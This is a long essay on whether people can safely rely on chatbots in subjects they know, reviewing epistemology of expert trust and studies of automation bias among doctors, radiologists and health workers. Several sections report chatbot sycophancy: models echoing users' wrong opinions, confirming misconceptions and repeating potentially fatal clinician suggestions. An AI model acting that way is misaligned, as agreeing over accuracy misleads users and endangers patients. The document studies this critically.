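No one could follow a rule against accepting what they cannot check if it applied to every source, though such a rule is a natural defence of epistemic safeguarding. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) begins with things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of them, but not for all. He calls complete intellectual independence a "romantic ideal" and argues that pursuing it would leave him with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

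Hardwig argues that a layperson can rationally believe something if they have good reasons to think an expert has good reasons to believe it, even if they don't know or understand the expert's reasons. A patient usually does better to accept a doctor's diagnosis than to read a little and diagnose themselves.

Experts also depend on one another. In one of Hardwig's examples, a physics paper with 99 authors reported 47 events involving charmed particles. About 50 physicists had spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. No one person could have done the experiment, and many of the authors would not have known how the team got a particular number. Much of what people know in a familiar subject rests on trust too. A student who checks a chatbot's answer about the periodic table against memory is comparing the chatbot with the teacher or textbook they learned from. That check is still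 useful if the teacher or textbook is more reliable than the chatbot.

Hardwig criticises the ideal of judging the evidence for oneself, but Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, defends a limited form of it and suggests that it is appropriate for people who serve as experts. Together, the two positions seem to reverse epistemic safeguarding, since they imply that people should think for themselves in their own field and defer to others outside it. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because experts still use their own judgement when they carefully check a chatbot's answer, though not much of it if they accept whatever does not look wrong.

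Hardwig's argument supports relying on experts in unfamiliar subjects, but it does not show that people should rely on chatbots in the same way. A user would still need good reasons to think that a chatbot's answers rest on evidence somebody has examined.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers how a novice could get such reasons when deciding which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He discusses five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and other assessments, signs of bias, and track records. Most of these are weaker when the "expert" is a chatbot.

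A novice who cannot follow a technical argument may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other does not. Goldman warns that speed and polish are poor signs of knowledge, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses also have them. Chatbots can give a quick, polished reply to almost any objection, so the novice learns little from a debate between them. Agreement from a second chatbot adds little if the two make the same errors. Similarly, in Goldman's example, followers who believe whatever their guru tells them add no support for the guru's opinion.

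Benchmarks can partly serve as a chatbot's credentials, although an overall score may not show how accurate it is in a given field. Users should also give more weight to accuracy figures from independent testers than to figures from the company selling the chatbot, because a financial interest may bias the results. Goldman cites a study of published research on cancer drugs in which 38% of studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

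Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. A novice who cannot judge an expert's answers when they are given can still learn whether some of them were right, he argues, because some answers become checkable later. Few people could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. Someone who knows nothing about cars can tell whether a mechanic's repair worked. A chatbot user could likewise record whether the council accepted a form or the boiler restarted, and so learn something about the chatbot's accuracy without becoming an expert.

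Many answers never become checkable in this way, and some become checkable only after the damage is done. The record can also go out of date because, as Magnus points out, a developer may change a chatbot between conversations. Goldman describes his conclusion as mixed. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic about whether novices can reliably reach better justified judgements when experts disagree.

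### Is a chatbot's answer testimony?

Philosophers use "testimony" for what people learn from being told something. Some, including Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, hold that a listener has some reason to accept what anyone asserts, even without evidence that the speaker is reliable. If this principle extended to chatbots, users could believe an answer until they found a reason not to.

Further information can remove that initial justification. In one of Goldman's examples, you sit in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing cars. You may reasonably believe the descriptions until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is blindfolded. Magnus thinks chatbots are in a similar position, because they have a model of what people write but no independent contact with the world. He adds that testimony normally requires both competence and sincerity, and that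 a chatbot without beliefs cannot be sincere.

His argument is partly out of date. It was based on chatbots that could not consult the databases they claimed to have checked and gave no warning when they were guessing. Many current chatbots can search for sources, and some often decline to answer hard questions. These changes give users more evidence about whether an answer is likely to be right, though they do not show that chatbots have beliefs.

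A chatbot is not quite like an ordinary instrument either. Freiman (2023) rejects both categories for beliefs people get from conversational AI. Accounts of instruments usually concern signs and indicators, such as a thermometer reading, but a chatbot produces claims in ordinary language. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis, proposes treating AI as if it were a human testifier where that is appropriate, without settling whether it is one.

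The label matters less to a user than whether the answers are reliable. Magnus himself believes an online shop's website when it lists a product as out of stock, without needing to think the website is sincere. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*. They work at Google, which sells chatbots, but they propose demanding standards. They say AI systems should demonstrate their competence, make their claims testable and behave in intellectually responsible ways.

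A reliable chatbot may still leave a person without an understanding of the subject. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that language models can reliably pass on information that people have already justified, but that accepting it without understanding the reasons weakens people's own knowledge. Hila proposes that people should understand the basis for a claim or, where they cannot, consistently assess how reliable the source is. The second option allows people to rely on a well-tested chatbot in a subject they do not understand, which epistemic safeguarding forbids.

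### Does accuracy in one subject predict accuracy in another?

The easiest way to assess a source is to ask it about things you already know. If it gets those right, you might trust it about the rest. This is reasonable with a human expert because, as Magnus points out, it would be a coincidence if the expert's knowledge ended exactly where yours does.

Magnus found that the method could fail with ChatGPT 3.5. When he began a conversation by asking about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, it replied that it had no information. When he instead began by asking about inductive risk, a related and more widely discussed topic, it could give a good answer. But when he then asked how the thesis was related to inductive risk, it wrote several paragraphs that were often terrible. Someone who knew about inductive risk and used the first answer as a test would have trusted the second. This is one example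 from an old chatbot, but it shows that a chatbot can answer a familiar question well and still fail on a closely related one.

People can also ignore the failures they see. A newspaper reader finds an article on their own subject full of mistakes, then turns the page and believes the next article, on a subject they know less about. The novelist Michael Crichton called this habit "Gell-Mann amnesia", after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. It is an observation, not an experimental finding. Somebody who catches a chatbot inventing chemistry and then believes what it says about history is making the same mistake, which epistemic safeguarding prevents.

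But errors in a familiar subject can also make a chatbot look less reliable than it is. Experts tend to ask about obscure details in their own field, which chatbots handle badly, and about basic matters in other fields. A historian who sees several mistakes about a minor Hanseatic treaty should not assume that the chatbot is equally unreliable about how a mortgage works.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured how people generalise from one answer to another. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. After seeing how a model had answered a different question, they could change their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements about questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and literature.

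For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate, so the study does not suggest that one good answer about a television series makes people trust a chatbot's arithmetic. The mistakes came from connections that seemed sensible. For example, people who saw a model track the positions of players in a football match became more confident that it could solve a very similar problem, but the model, Llama-2 70B, got the second problem wrong.

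Vafa and colleagues also compared eight models with a statistical estimate of people's expectations. GPT-4 matched those expectations best for users who would rely on a model when they thought it more than 50% likely to be right, but it had the lowest score for users who required 99%. The 99% threshold suits somebody for whom a wrong answer does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good. A more capable model can therefore be riskier if its successes lead people to use it for the wrong questions. However, the eight scores at the 99% threshold ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and all the models are now very old.

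*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group did business tasks with or without GPT-4. The model improved their work on many tasks. On one that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 would get it wrong, consultants with access to the model were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without. "Jagged frontier" became a common name for the uneven boundary between what AI can and cannot do. The tasks were all consulting work, so working in a familiar field was not enough for the consultants to know which ones GPT-4 could do.

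*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) explains more broadly that a model may match people's average score on a test yet be inconsistent on questions where a person would be consistent. Someone who can solve one quadratic equation can probably solve another like it, but users cannot safely assume the same about a language model. Today's models are far more capable than those of 2024, and many of the old examples no longer make them fail. The newer benchmark results described earlier still suggest uneven ability, since no single model led in all six fields at the end of 2025.

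*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* treats this unevenness as both a danger and an opportunity. As in the biology and tenancy law example, knowing where a chatbot is reliable is worth more than knowing only its average accuracy, but users have to learn the reliable areas through experience. In the paper's mathematical model, the greatest remaining uncertainty about reliability is at most of order *γₜ*/*t*, where *t* is the number of observations and *γₜ* measures how complicated the pattern of strengths and weaknesses is. More experience reduces the uncertainty, but a more irregular pattern takes longer to learn.

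People who use chatbots only for tasks they already consider safe can miss improvements elsewhere, like the student who stopped asking them about history. The paper calls this an "abstention trap".

The occasional ten-question test suggested for that student gives useful but limited evidence. Suppose a tenant tests a chatbot on ten questions with known answers from a housing charity's website. A chatbot that is right 95% of the time in this subject would get all ten right in about 60% of such tests, while one that is right 70% of the time would do so in only 3%. A perfect score would be strong evidence for the better chatbot if these were the only two possibilities. It would not rule out an accuracy of 85%, since a chatbot that accurate would still get a perfect score about one time in five. The questions would also have to resemble the ones the tenant wants to ask, because a chatbot that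 explains deposits well may be wrong about eviction.

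## How errors get past users in subjects they know

The worked example assumed that users notice 80% of wrong answers in a familiar subject and 10% in an unfamiliar one. Experiments with professionals suggest that knowledge raises the detection rate, but 80% can be far too high. In one experiment, most of the doctors missed each error that researchers had put into routine messages to patients.

These experiments test the main assumption of epistemic safeguarding, that people recognise wrong answers in subjects they know. They don't test the strategy itself, because researchers gave participants an AI system and a task, usually in the participants' own field, instead of letting them choose a subject where they could check the answers.

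### How automation bias works

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of research on AI in medical diagnosis.

The bias can develop in three steps. First, the person reads the recommendation before forming a view, so it becomes their starting point. Second, it shapes what they look for. A historian who reads that a Hanseatic town declined because its harbour silted up will probably think of evidence about silt before evidence about war. Third, the person finds some support for the recommendation and stops searching before reaching the evidence against it.

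Users miss errors partly because their attention is limited. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which covered aviation, medicine and the military and attributed automation bias to how people divide their attention. People with many things to monitor tend to neglect the ones a machine already seems to be monitoring.

Chatbot users often search very little. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it's shallow* describes an experiment in which roughly 800 people used a version of ChatGPT that linked to its sources. Only about one in four clicked any link.

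People treat human advice in a similar way. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, which they believed came from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice harmed their diagnoses about equally in both cases.

### Experts given wrong advice

Sánchez thinks the clearest estimate of the effect comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), although the experiment did not involve a chatbot. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories that help doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each one. Its first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

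In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) used real commercial software instead. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans. They read each scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the software's marks and once without. On half the scans, the software had marked something harmless as an aneurysm. The table shows the results of both studies by experience.

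| Radiologists' experience | Mammograms rated correctly after a right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly after a wrong suggestion | Harmless findings rated "certainly not" an aneurysm without AI | The same findings with a false AI mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| High | 82% | 46% | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

Experience helped in both studies. The false marks strongly influenced the least experienced readers of the brain scans but had no overall effect on the most experienced ones. In the mammography study, however, even the most experienced group assigned the wrong category more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. These radiologists averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*.

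The mammography figures probably exaggerate the danger. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how many of the 12 the radiologists would have misread on their own. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the readings. The aneurysm study may be too reassuring, because its most experienced group had only three people.

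As in the worked example, the people most easily misled, here the least experienced readers, also had the most to gain from the aneurysm software. They found 69% of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it, while the most experienced readers improved only from 94% to 97%.

Language models can mislead doctors too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. About 70% of them did, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial.

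The researchers put deliberate errors into the suggestions that half of the physicians received for three of the six cases. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. The training did not prevent the effect, but Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether training reduced it.

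Specialists also accept errors that nobody planted. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians who work in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an AI assistant's answer and the passages it cited, judged whether the passages supported it, and either kept or changed their own answer.

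The assistant raised overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 cases, a physician started with the right answer and the assistant gave a wrong one. The physician dropped the right answer in 17 of these cases, or about 35%.

The citations seem to have mattered a great deal. Physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the passages supported the wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. A passage about the right disease and the right drug can seem to support an answer without establishing it. These numbers are small, though, and the cause may partly run the other way, since physicians who already found the wrong answer convincing may have been more willing to see the passages as support.

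Pathologists seem to have resisted wrong advice better in two recent studies. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the percentage was above 25%. The 560 include assessments where the advice was right, so the rate when the advice was wrong was higher than 7%.

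*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Twelve observations, or about one for every ten wrong predictions, met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error.

How hard an answer is to check may explain some of this variation. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI support raised the number of cancers found by breast screening from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000. Sánchez suggests that AI helps in such tasks because it points to a place on an image where the doctor can easily look again. Checking a written diagnosis, by contrast, takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis, but it fits the results of the maze experiments.

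### Why people accept advice they could have rejected

Users who know the right answer will still miss a chatbot's error if they never compare its advice with what they know. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, studied 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India. The workers averaged about 15 years of experience but had never used a chatbot based on a large language model. They looked at mock-ups of WhatsApp chats and said whether they would follow the advice, some of which was wrong.

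A friendly version of the chatbot presented its advice as coming from a fellow health worker in the area, while an official version cited Health Department guidelines. On routine questions, such as when to give a vaccine, the workers accepted 90% of the friendly version's wrong answers, 56% of a plain version's, and 9% of the official version's.

One worker said the friendly chatbot had confirmed something she did every day, so "I didn't stop to think". Another already knew the right answer, but the official style made her slow down and compare: "That's how I saw the mistake". The workers still liked the friendly version best. They chose it in 53 of its 61 comparisons with other versions, and chose the official one in 11 of 61.

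The difference between the two styles is very large, but it rests on few answers. The percentages correspond to 18 of 20 wrong answers for the friendly version and one of 11 for the official one. The workers also responded to mock-ups rather than treating patients. If the official style worked because it was unusual, the benefit might fade as people got used to it. More experienced workers tended to follow wrong advice less often, but this pattern was not statistically significant.

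Noticing a conflict is not always enough either. One worker read that a child who had missed the measles and rubella vaccine at nine months should not get it later. This was wrong, and she had never heard it before, but the chatbot added that a colleague had given the same advice, so she thought it might be a new rule she had not learned yet.

In a cybersecurity experiment reported in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot to give a similar excuse. It recommended passwords of three or four characters and explained that modern practice no longer required long ones. Such a claim is hard to rebut from memory, because rules do change and people know their knowledge can be out of date.

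The 15 participants knew Windows but were not security professionals. Each used the chatbot for five tasks in setting up a computer. It gave mostly sound advice for the first three, and then the researchers secretly switched to the version that gave bad advice. Participants completed 16 of the 30 remaining tasks (two each) by following the bad advice.

Participants' everyday knowledge gave them some protection. Most distrusted the advice to disable the automatic screen lock because they could see the risk of leaving a work computer unlocked. But several accepted the advice to run more than one antivirus program at once, which sounds sensible to anyone who doesn't know that a computer should run only one. Participants were divided about the short passwords, even though passwords are a familiar topic.

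Four participants rated their trust in the chatbot very low but still completed the task, some by following the bad advice. One wrote that they would not trust a chatbot to help an average person set up a computer securely, yet opened two risky firewall ports on its advice. Another, who had never configured a firewall, followed the instructions with "little confidence in their correctness". Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance implies that people can doubt a machine and still act on its output.

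The participants had no internet access and had agreed to finish the tasks, so they had fewer alternatives than people at home. Even so, the result somewhat supports setting limits in advance. Someone who had ruled out using a chatbot for firewalls before starting would not have had to reject its advice halfway through the job. The same rule would not have helped with the passwords, which most people would consider a familiar subject.

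### Missing information

An answer can mislead without containing a false statement. Suppose a patient with a sore knee asks about painkillers, and a chatbot drafts a reply for the doctor to send. The draft recommends ibuprofen at a correct dose, taken with food, but does not ask whether the patient takes blood thinners, which can make ibuprofen dangerous. The doctor could agree with every sentence and still send a harmful reply.

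To notice an omission, people have to recall what should be there, which is harder than recognising a false statement. This is a serious problem for epistemic safeguarding, which helps most in subjects where people can judge answers they could not have produced. In those subjects, they may not be able to list what a complete answer should contain.

Experts can become less observant when other kinds of AI fail to give a warning. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but a possible explanation comes from the aneurysm study. Some of the radiologists in it assumed that the software's makers had designed it to miss very little, and were not very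 worried about aneurysms it had failed to mark.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors, in which researchers compared AI-drafted replies with the doctors' own. The AI drafts frequently skipped follow-up questions, according to Shryock in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*. They were also often too long, which could make a missing question harder to notice.

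### Small errors in mostly correct text

False statements are harder to spot when most of the surrounding text is right. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) summarises an experiment in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. The physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it.

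PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the problem in each faulty draft. They sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. According to Medical Economics, all but one sent at least one message with an error. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

Between 13 and 15 physicians failed to deal adequately with each problem, so the detection rate was about 25% to 35%. If the detection rate in the worked example's familiar subject were 30% instead of 80%, about 3.7% of the accepted answers would be wrong, not much better than the 4.6% in the unfamiliar subject. Using the chatbot would stop saving time once an uncaught error wasted about 37 minutes, compared with 131 minutes at the 80% rate. Four drafts are too few to estimate the detection rate for ordinary errors reliably, but the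 experiment shows that working in one's own profession does not guarantee a high one.

Spot checks offer limited protection. If one of the 20 statements in an answer is false, someone who checks five at random has a 25% chance of checking the false one. The other 75% of the time, they will find nothing wrong and may then trust the whole answer more.

How obvious an error is also matters. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined AI feedback on statistics exams. On a question about owning cats and dogs, the model invented birds and fishes, which a student would probably notice. The paper describes convincing but wrong explanations of statistical concepts as a greater concern, because students may learn them without realising they are wrong.

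Experts can find subtle errors when they set out to evaluate an answer. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten researchers assessed chatbot answers to scholarly questions in their own fields. Without a list of errors to look for, all ten identified some kind of incorrect answer, including some that confused technical concepts. The study doesn't show how many errors they missed. The researchers were also reading to judge the answers, while the physicians were reading to reply to patients. People who use a chatbot to save time will usually read more like the physicians.

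### Misjudging where your knowledge ends

Epistemic safeguarding also requires people to recognize which subjects they know. People often overrate their understanding of something until they have to explain it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this mistake the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. In their experiments, people rated how well they understood everyday devices, such as zips, and then tried to explain step by step how the devices worked. Afterwards, they rated their understanding lower.

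Following an explanation takes less knowledge than finding a mistake in it. A student who can follow an explanation of titration may feel that they know the topic before they can spot errors in it. If they then treat titration as a safe topic to ask a chatbot about, they will check its answers less carefully while they are still likely to miss errors.

Stevens' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) describes a similar result with a chatbot for learning introductory statistics. The researchers programmed some errors into the chatbot and asked 177 people to report any problems. Participants had a textbook and search engines, and could earn a small bonus for reporting errors, but had only about a 15% chance of reporting one.

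Some participants checked an answer only if it seemed to conflict with what they already knew. This works badly for people who know little about a subject or have wrong ideas about it. Participants who encountered errors got 25–30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60–66% for those who did not. The gap was larger for people with less prior knowledge, so knowledge seemed to help. Most participants were probably not experts in statistics, but some evidently thought they knew enough to decide which answers needed checking.

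The back pain question in Mayerhofer and colleagues' study and the research reported by Live Science suggest that using AI may also make people more overconfident. This evidence is indirect, because it does not show whether AI makes people misjudge which subjects they know.

### What improves detection

One simple precaution is for users to write down their own answer before looking at the chatbot's. They then don't start from the chatbot's answer, and they can easily see where the two disagree. This also helps against the illusion of explanatory depth, because users who cannot write an answer learn that they know less than they thought.

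Research on human advice suggests that seeing another opinion first affects judgement. In British breast screening, two people read each mammogram. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* cites an earlier study of cases where the first reader wanted to call a woman back for more tests. Second readers who could see that opinion were more likely to agree with it than those who could not. The paper itself found that the two readers agreed more often when the first was the more experienced, but it found no harm to the screening service's results.

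However, answering first does not remove the problem. The dermatology physicians answered first and still gave up 17 of 48 right answers when the assistant was wrong. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* also made their own estimates first. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses compared with conventional resources, whether it gave the first or second opinion. The trial shows that AI can help in either order, but it does not show which order makes wrong advice easier to reject.

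Answering first also takes time. In the worked example, a right answer in the familiar subject saves the user only two minutes, and working out the answer alone would use up most of that. A rough answer may be a good compromise. The historian could write down the decade she thinks a treaty was signed in, then ask the chatbot for the exact date. She would notice an answer that was off by 50 years, but perhaps not one that was off by a year.

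To catch omissions, users could list what a good reply should cover before reading it. A doctor might write "other medicines, kidney problems, allergies", then check whether the reply about ibuprofen asks about them. The method follows from how omissions escape notice, but none of these experiments tested it.

The evidence for other remedies is mixed. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not stop biased AI advice from making clinicians less accurate. According to RSNA, Dratsch suggests showing users how confident the AI is, teaching them how it works and making them feel accountable for their decisions. But the confidence indicators in Warren and colleagues' experiment affected people's ratings whether or not the answer was right. People who trusted the statistics chatbot less did report its errors more often, although several participants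 in the cybersecurity study followed advice they distrusted.

Reducing time pressure may do more to reduce the size of mistakes than their number. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists abandoned correct judgements about as often with time pressure as without it, but their estimates were further from the truth when they were rushed.

Answering first is probably still the best of these precautions for a familiar subject, because it makes people use their knowledge before the chatbot can influence them. The evidence for it is indirect. A better test would show experts the same wrong chatbot answers, have half of them answer the questions themselves first, and count the errors each group caught.

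## Agreement and persuasion that fact-checking does not catch

Users who write down their own answer first get little protection if they then show it to the chatbot. A sycophantic chatbot, one that puts agreement ahead of accuracy, may repeat a mistaken answer back to them, and they accept it because it matches what they already believe. Epistemic safeguarding depends on users comparing replies with what they know, so sycophancy can undermine it in the subjects where they feel safe. The strategy also gives little protection when a chatbot argues for an opinion, because there may be no wrong fact to notice. The research on agreement and persuasion does not test the strategy itself, but it shows how both can get past a user's checks.

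### Checking against a mistaken belief

Suppose a user has beliefs about 100 points in a familiar subject and is wrong about 10. A chatbot that is right 95% of the time will contradict about 9.5 of the mistaken beliefs, giving the user a reason to check each one. If the user states their belief every time and the chatbot echoes it 40% of the time, the chatbot will contradict only about 5.7 of the mistaken beliefs (60% of 9.5).

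The echoing also makes the chatbot look more accurate, even though its real accuracy falls from 95% to 93%. A user who scores it against their own beliefs will think the first chatbot is right on about 86% of points and the echoing one on about 92%, assuming that the user and the chatbot make the same mistake whenever both are wrong. Keeping score in a familiar subject normally helps people calibrate their trust, but here it leads them to trust the less accurate chatbot more.

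Real models do echo users' wrong answers. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) tested 14 publicly downloadable models on about 42,000 factual questions. They asked each question alone, with a correct opinion attached, and with an incorrect one. Every model was less accurate when the user stated a wrong opinion.

The wording of the opinion made a large difference. When the user wrote "We think the answer is X" and asked what "we" think, a wrong X cut average accuracy from 57% to 28%. Opinions that the user was "not very sure" about had the least influence. Claiming or disclaiming expertise made little difference. Chatbots may still echo people who know a subject well more often, because those people probably hedge less. Larger models adopted fewer wrong opinions, so the strongest current chatbots, which Seo and colleagues did not test, may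 do better.

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when clinicians share their reasoning with a model. They gave 61 published hospital cases to eight models in 21 configurations. Each model first listed possible diagnoses by itself. The researchers then gave it the case again with a clinician's reasoning attached, and told it to do its own analysis anyway.

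On average, the models included the right diagnosis 20 percentage points more often than they had alone when the clinician's list contained it, and about 5 points less often when the list left it out. Some of the gain was probably just the models repeating the list. The drop varied widely by model, from 30 points for GPT-4o, an old model, to almost none for Gemini 3 Pro.

Expert reviewers rated some of the clinician's suggestions as potentially fatal, the most serious category. GPT-4o repeated 78% of these, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting. A doctor who sees their own suggestion in the chatbot's list could easily mistake it for a second opinion. When Lopez and colleagues told three models that the clinician was unsure, the models recovered the accuracy they had lost to bad reasoning and kept the benefit of good reasoning.

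### True examples that support a wrong idea

A chatbot can strengthen a mistaken belief without saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) adapted a classic psychology puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "even numbers that go up by two".

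The 557 participants each played three rounds with a chatbot running GPT-5.1. In each round they saw three numbers, guessed the rule behind them and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. The chatbot then gave them a new example. All the examples were supposed to fit the true rule, but the researchers varied how the chatbot chose them.

| How the chatbot chose examples | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
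|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions about choosing examples | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

In a fifth group, the chatbot had instructions to praise participants and agree with them, and 11.8% of the participants found the rule. People using the ordinary chatbot did no better than people using one with instructions to confirm their guesses. A participant who guessed "up by two" might see 8, 10, 12, which also fits the true rule, so checking it would reveal no error.

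Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that even a perfectly rational person would be misled if they did not know how the chatbot chose its examples. Suppose there are 100 possible sets of even numbers, 10 of which go up by two, and a user thinks the narrow rule (even numbers that go up by two) and the true rule (any even numbers) are equally likely. If examples are drawn at random from the sets that fit the rule, 8, 10, 12 has a one in 10 chance of appearing under the narrow rule and a one in 100 chance under the true one. Seeing it should raise the user's confidence in the narrow rule from 50% to 91%, and a second such example should raise it to 99%. But if the chatbot picks examples to fit the user's guess, it would show something like 8, 10, 12 under either rule, so the example is no evidence for which one is true.

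A user who gives a hypothesis *h* the probability *p*(*h*) and sees an example *d* should revise that probability to *p*(*d*|*h*)*p*(*h*)/*p*(*d*), where *p*(*d*) is the probability of the example across all hypotheses. Suppose users choose their guesses in proportion to *p*(*h*), and the chatbot draws an example to fit each guess. Each example then appears with probability *p*(*d*), so averaging the revised beliefs over all the examples cancels *p*(*d*) and leaves the original *p*(*h*). The users as a group have learned nothing, even though each has become surer of their initial guess.

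The puzzle was abstract, had low stakes and took most people about five minutes, so the effect could be different for views people have thought through about their own field. More people also dropped out before the final confidence rating in the group that saw random examples (16%) than in the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed (2%). About 70% of the people who saw random examples still failed to find the rule, but they lost confidence in their wrong guesses, which might have led them to keep looking.

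### Asking instead of telling

Sycophancy can do a lot of harm to people with partial knowledge of a subject without their noticing it. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning to repair two faulty prediction programs, each with four planted errors. The students used a chatbot designed to confirm their misconceptions for one program and a chatbot that corrected those misconceptions for the other.

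Students achieved 49% of the possible improvement on average with the corrective chatbot. With the sycophantic one, they achieved 5%, which was not distinguishable from zero. Their mistaken beliefs improved only with the corrective chatbot. Yet 71% of the students said they noticed no difference between the two, and they rated both equally helpful and reliable.

The two chatbots in the experiment differed more than the chatbots people actually use. The researchers had another model use the solutions to identify each student's misconceptions, and gave the results to both chatbots. Even so, these students had the kind of partial knowledge that should make epistemic safeguarding most useful.

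Bo and colleagues had the students write down their ideas about the errors first, and encouraged them to share those ideas with the chatbot. In pilot tests, some people had instead asked open questions such as "tell me what's wrong with the code". These questions revealed little about what they believed, and the two chatbots then behaved alike. This suggests refining the advice to answer first, so that people write their answer down but don't show it to the chatbot until it has given its own.

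*Ask Don't Tell* (2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, supports this. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues wrote 40 debatable questions, such as "Is al dente pasta preferable to soft pasta?", and reworded each as statements, beliefs and convictions. They gave every version to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had two AI models grade the replies for sycophancy.

Replies to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy. Replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher, and their scores rose with the certainty the user expressed. Telling a model to rephrase the user's statement as a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic.

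The study shows that asking reduces flattery and agreement, but not that it makes answers more accurate, because the questions had no clear right answers. A question can also reveal the answer the user hopes for. Batista and Griffiths point out that a chatbot is likely to agree with someone who asks "Are movies getting longer, or is it just me?", and equally likely to agree if the person replaces "longer" with "shorter".

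### Advice with no right answer to check

Users find it harder to ask neutrally about their own behaviour, as in the quarrel with a sister described earlier. The user knows the facts of the quarrel but cannot look up who should apologise.

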